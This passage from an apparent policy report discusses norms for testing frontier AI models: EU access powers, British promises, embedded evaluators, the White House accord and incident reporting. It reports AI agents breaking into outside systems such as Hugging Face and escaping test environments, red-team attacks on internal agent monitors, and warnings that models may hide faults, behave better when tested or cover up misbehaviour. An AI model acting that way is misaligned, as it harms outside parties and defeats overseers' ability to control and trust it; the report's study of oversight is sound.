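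Both sides should report incidents quickly. UK AISI took six days to tell OpenAI what it had found. Developers were slow to share warnings too. OpenAI later said that by 20 July it had found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. That was five days before the first unsanctioned action in UK AISI's test. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July, two days after UK AISI had stopped its runs. Neither OpenAI's nor UK AISI's statement of 4 August mentions a private warning before the test. A warning might have persuaded UK AISI to restrict the network in time.

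An agreement should therefore give each side a named contact and a deadline, set in hours, for first reporting a failure. A laboratory on a classified network could send a short unclassified notice with the model version, the date and the kind of failure, and give the details to developer staff with security clearances. Outsiders whom an agent has targeted need a warning at least as urgently, because its code may still be running on their systems.

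## What norms govern these arrangements?

European Union law lets officials demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. Elsewhere, access depends mostly on promises, and a developer that breaks one risks bad publicity but usually no legal penalty. Developers decide which allied governments may test their models, but the American government can overrule them. Researchers, officials and campaigners have proposed further norms, such as publishing the terms of tests and agreeing in advance how to report incidents.

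### The norms in force

| Norm | What the developer has to do | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Give the European Commission the access it demands for an evaluation | The Commission's AI Office | A fine, and in urgent cases possibly an order keeping the model off the market |
| Promises to Britain (2023) | Give early or priority access for safety research | The British government, which does not report on it | Bad publicity |
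| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Give outside researchers access like an employee's | The evaluators, so far as they may publish | Bad publicity |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | The auditor and a committee of the company's own board | No legal penalty |

### The European power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers general-purpose models, including the frontier models that companies offer in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the developer's documents are not enough to establish this. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can demand access through an API, which lets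 other software send queries to the model, or by deeper means such as the source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline.

The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go much further, listing access to the weights, the machines that run the model and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' work. The regulation does not specify whether officials could take away a copy of the weights, so this access may not amount to custody of them.

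Article 101 of the Act caps the fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some concerned security and outside evaluations, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their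 test environments (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). There appears to be no public case yet of the Commission using Article 92 to demand access to a model.

The Commission will also need somewhere to run its tests. It is building secure test environments of its own, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

Article 92 does not require a developer to wait for a test before releasing a model. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not govern a European weapons laboratory's use of a model.

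### Britain's early-access promises

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November, at the first international summit on AI safety, a larger group of companies supported government testing before release. The promises set no deadlines and did not specify which version of a model the testers would get.

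Politico reported in April 2024 that the companies had mostly not delivered. Among the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release.

UK AISI's access then improved. By 2025 it had a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving it unreleased safeguards to attack. In spring 2026, it was the only European authority that had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But that September, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

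Developers can keep a promise to give access even when they face no penalty for breaking it, perhaps because the testers find faults that the developers want to fix. But Britain cannot require them to give it access.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer's company with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluators so far come from private organisations, but the terms of their access still matter to government bodies because they show how much a developer can reveal without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

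Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised such access on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

In October Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators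 get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November have narrower terms. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. METR will study one large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each team member and chooses which staff they may interview.

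Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. He pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so later ones could still provide what Altman promised.

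### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

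The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves. None of the four commitments gives a government body access to a model, so the accord supplements CAISI's tests without replacing them. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said its four November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

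A public promise can have legal consequences even when nobody can enforce it as a contract. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can sue a company that deceives its customers. But the accord's wording is so general that it would be hard to prove a company had broken it.

### Give the least access that serves the purpose

A model can leak through any person or machine with access to it. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers keep models on their own machines and let outsiders use them only through controlled channels. The European regulation also requires access to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Attackers can also target testers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes the attackers got no sensitive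 information.

The main objection, made in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), is that testers who can only send queries will miss important faults. They have to find the wording that makes a model misbehave largely by trial and error. A tester who can work with the weights can calculate which changes to a question push the model towards a dangerous answer, and can fine-tune the model to bring out an ability it doesn't normally show. She may then learn from training data and internal documents why the model behaves as it does.

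By 2026 testers were getting more than ordinary query access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. In October METR also asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones.

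In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says one of its aims is to find out whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour. If a model has learned to hide a fault, more questions may not expose it, but the training records might. Deeper access has already exposed other problems. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, METR and its partners attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents and found new weaknesses in both. A tester sending queries to the public model could not have examined those systems.

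More access helps little without enough time and staff to use it. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

The norm can survive the objection if the question decides how deep the access goes:

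| What the tester wants to know | Access likely to be needed |
|---|---|
| Can the model plan a cyber attack? | Queries to a version without safeguards, with its reasoning visible |
| Would the developer notice its own agents misbehaving? | The monitoring system and its records |
| Did training teach the model to hide a fault? | Training data, earlier versions and the staff who trained it |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | The weights, though even a long search may find nothing |

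None of these tests requires a government to hold its own copy of the weights unless the tester's questions are secret. Otherwise, testers can study the weights on the developer's premises, under the developer's security.

Testers cannot always predict what access they will need, so an agreement should also let them request more. For example, a tester with query access might notice that a model behaves much better whenever it mentions being tested. She could then request the training records for that behaviour, and the developer would have to agree or give a written reason for refusing.

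### Keep testers apart from customers and regulators

A developer has less reason to hide a weakness from a tester that cannot punish it or cancel its contracts. CAISI is in the same department as the export-control bureau. The NSA, which assesses covered models, is an intelligence agency and could have its own use for the hacking abilities it assesses. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the choice of the NSA over a civilian body significant.

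The FRONTIER Act would give oversight to a civilian agency. A group of private evaluators proposed a similar separation in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

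But separating testers from regulators could keep a warning from the people able to act on it. If testers find that a model gives a novice a working recipe for a nerve agent, a regulator needs to know before the release. For this reason, the EU has given the Commission the power both to test and to punish. Few people have the necessary skills, and splitting them between agencies could also leave each agency with too few.

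The answer is to control which information moves between the two roles. A written rule could require testers to report any serious and immediate danger to the regulator but forbid them to pass on other weaknesses that the developer volunteered. American aviation has a comparable system, in which pilots report their mistakes to NASA and the aviation regulator generally cannot use those reports to punish them.

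Existing arrangements contain parts of such a rule. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with the developer and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

### Publish the terms and summary findings

The White House has not published its framework for testing covered models. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. METR wants developers to let evaluators publish their assessments promptly and say what they could not examine.

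There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service that learned which model had scored highest for hacking would know which weights to steal. Developers also have to give the government confidential details, and may share fewer if they expect officials to publish them.

None of this is a strong reason to hide the procedure. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. Her source said that it defines neither term clearly. She also reports that an assortment of officials, not a single agency, would carry out the reviews. If the text had been public, outsiders might have noticed both problems before the first review. Without it, they cannot judge whether the government treats competitors equally or reviews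 models thoroughly.

The EU's regulation shows that a government can publish its procedure and still keep secrets. Anyone can read how the Commission will demand access and choose its experts, but the experts must protect the developer's confidential information. The American government could likewise publish its framework's rules and keep the test questions classified. It could also publish a yearly summary of how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often it asked for changes. If there were only two or three reviews a year, officials might have to delay the summary so that readers could not guess which model had failed.

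Developers should face the same norm, because some of them also control what testers may publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over evaluators' reports in October. Both companies disputed parts of that description. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports and that it redacts only confidential information.

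Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a useful compromise. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers know that information is missing even though they don't know what it is.

### Treat developers alike

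Two developers with equally dangerous models should face the same tests and the same consequences. That did not happen in June 2026, when Anthropic received an export order and OpenAI received a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, said the administration's approach looked more arbitrary than its predecessor's.

A written standard would also protect developers that prefer not to take part. Ropes & Gray expects that if many companies adopt voluntary rules, those rules will become a standard that others have to meet, and warns that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

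Developers differ in how able and willing they are to give a government early access. A start-up might not be able to spare its engineers for a month of testing, while OpenAI can. A Chinese company is unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA, and Ropes & Gray notes that any foreign developer might face objections from its own government if it did.

The government can treat developers equally without using identical procedures. It could apply the same threshold to every model and then adjust how the work is done, for example by sending its own staff to help a small company. It can also test a foreign open-weight model without the developer's help once the weights are public, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. The reported exclusion of open models from the White House framework is hard to defend as equal treatment, because it would treat two models with the same hacking ability differently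 even though the open one is harder to withdraw.

### Agree on incident reporting and withdrawal in advance

After a serious incident, a developer and a government body may disagree about what happened and who is allowed to investigate. METR's July 2026 proposal for outside investigations covers the questions they should answer, the access they need and how to share findings. The EU already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

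European experience shows that such a duty is not enough by itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

An agreement has to define what counts as an incident, because a developer that reports only successful break-ins would give officials a very different total from one that also reports failed attempts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A workable definition might cover any attempt by a model to reach a system outside its task, whether or not it succeeded.

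Reports made quickly are often wrong, and a company that fears a lawsuit will want its lawyers to check every word. The agreement could let the developer label its first notice provisional, and could promise not to penalise honest mistakes in it. METR warned in October that AI systems may start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so the developer or laboratory should keep the records reliable by storing logs where the model cannot alter them.

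A laboratory that uses a model on the developer's servers could lose access in the middle of a project, so it needs notice of any withdrawal and a replacement. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants contingency plans for cases in which companies restrict or revoke access.

When the laboratory holds the weights, the developer can only ask it to stop using them. Officials may refuse to let a company interrupt defence work, especially if they suspect that it simply dislikes the project. The agreement could therefore set different rules for dangerous faults and policy objections. If the developer documented a dangerous fault, the laboratory would have to suspend the affected use within, say, a day, and a named official could restart it only after a written review. The laboratory could continue a project that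 the developer merely disapproved of, as long as the agreement allowed the work.

### Which allied governments get access

Most of the leading developers are American, so other governments have to ask them for access. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without reaching an agreement. Anthropic authorised access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in early June, but a month later ENISA still had not tried the model because the Commission and Anthropic were negotiating the conditions of the test. ABC Color reported that the American restrictions that June had further complicated the talks.

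The Commission responded in July with a plan to write common criteria for access and to set up its own system for evaluating models in 2027. It accepted that security can justify restrictions but complained that companies seldom explain how they choose who gets a model.

American officials can influence that choice by asking a developer to let them finish first, as the White House did that autumn with models meant for UK AISI, or by requiring an export licence. A licence requirement could conflict with European law. If the Commission demanded access under Article 92 while the requirement was in force, the developer might be unable to obey both governments. It would then have to get a licence, risk a European fine or perhaps withdraw the model from Europe. No such conflict has become public.

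The United States has a reasonable security argument for controlling access, since each government that gets access could become a source of leaks. The Decoder reported that when a reporter asked how the Commission would protect a model like Mythos, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions without describing them. But allied governments and companies use much of the same software as American ones, and attackers can exploit a flaw in it anywhere.

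A standing licence could serve both interests. The Commerce Department would approve specific allied testing bodies in advance, provided they met a security standard, and developers could then give them access without asking the department each time. The department could still suspend the licence after a leak, but it would have to name the body concerned and give its reasons.
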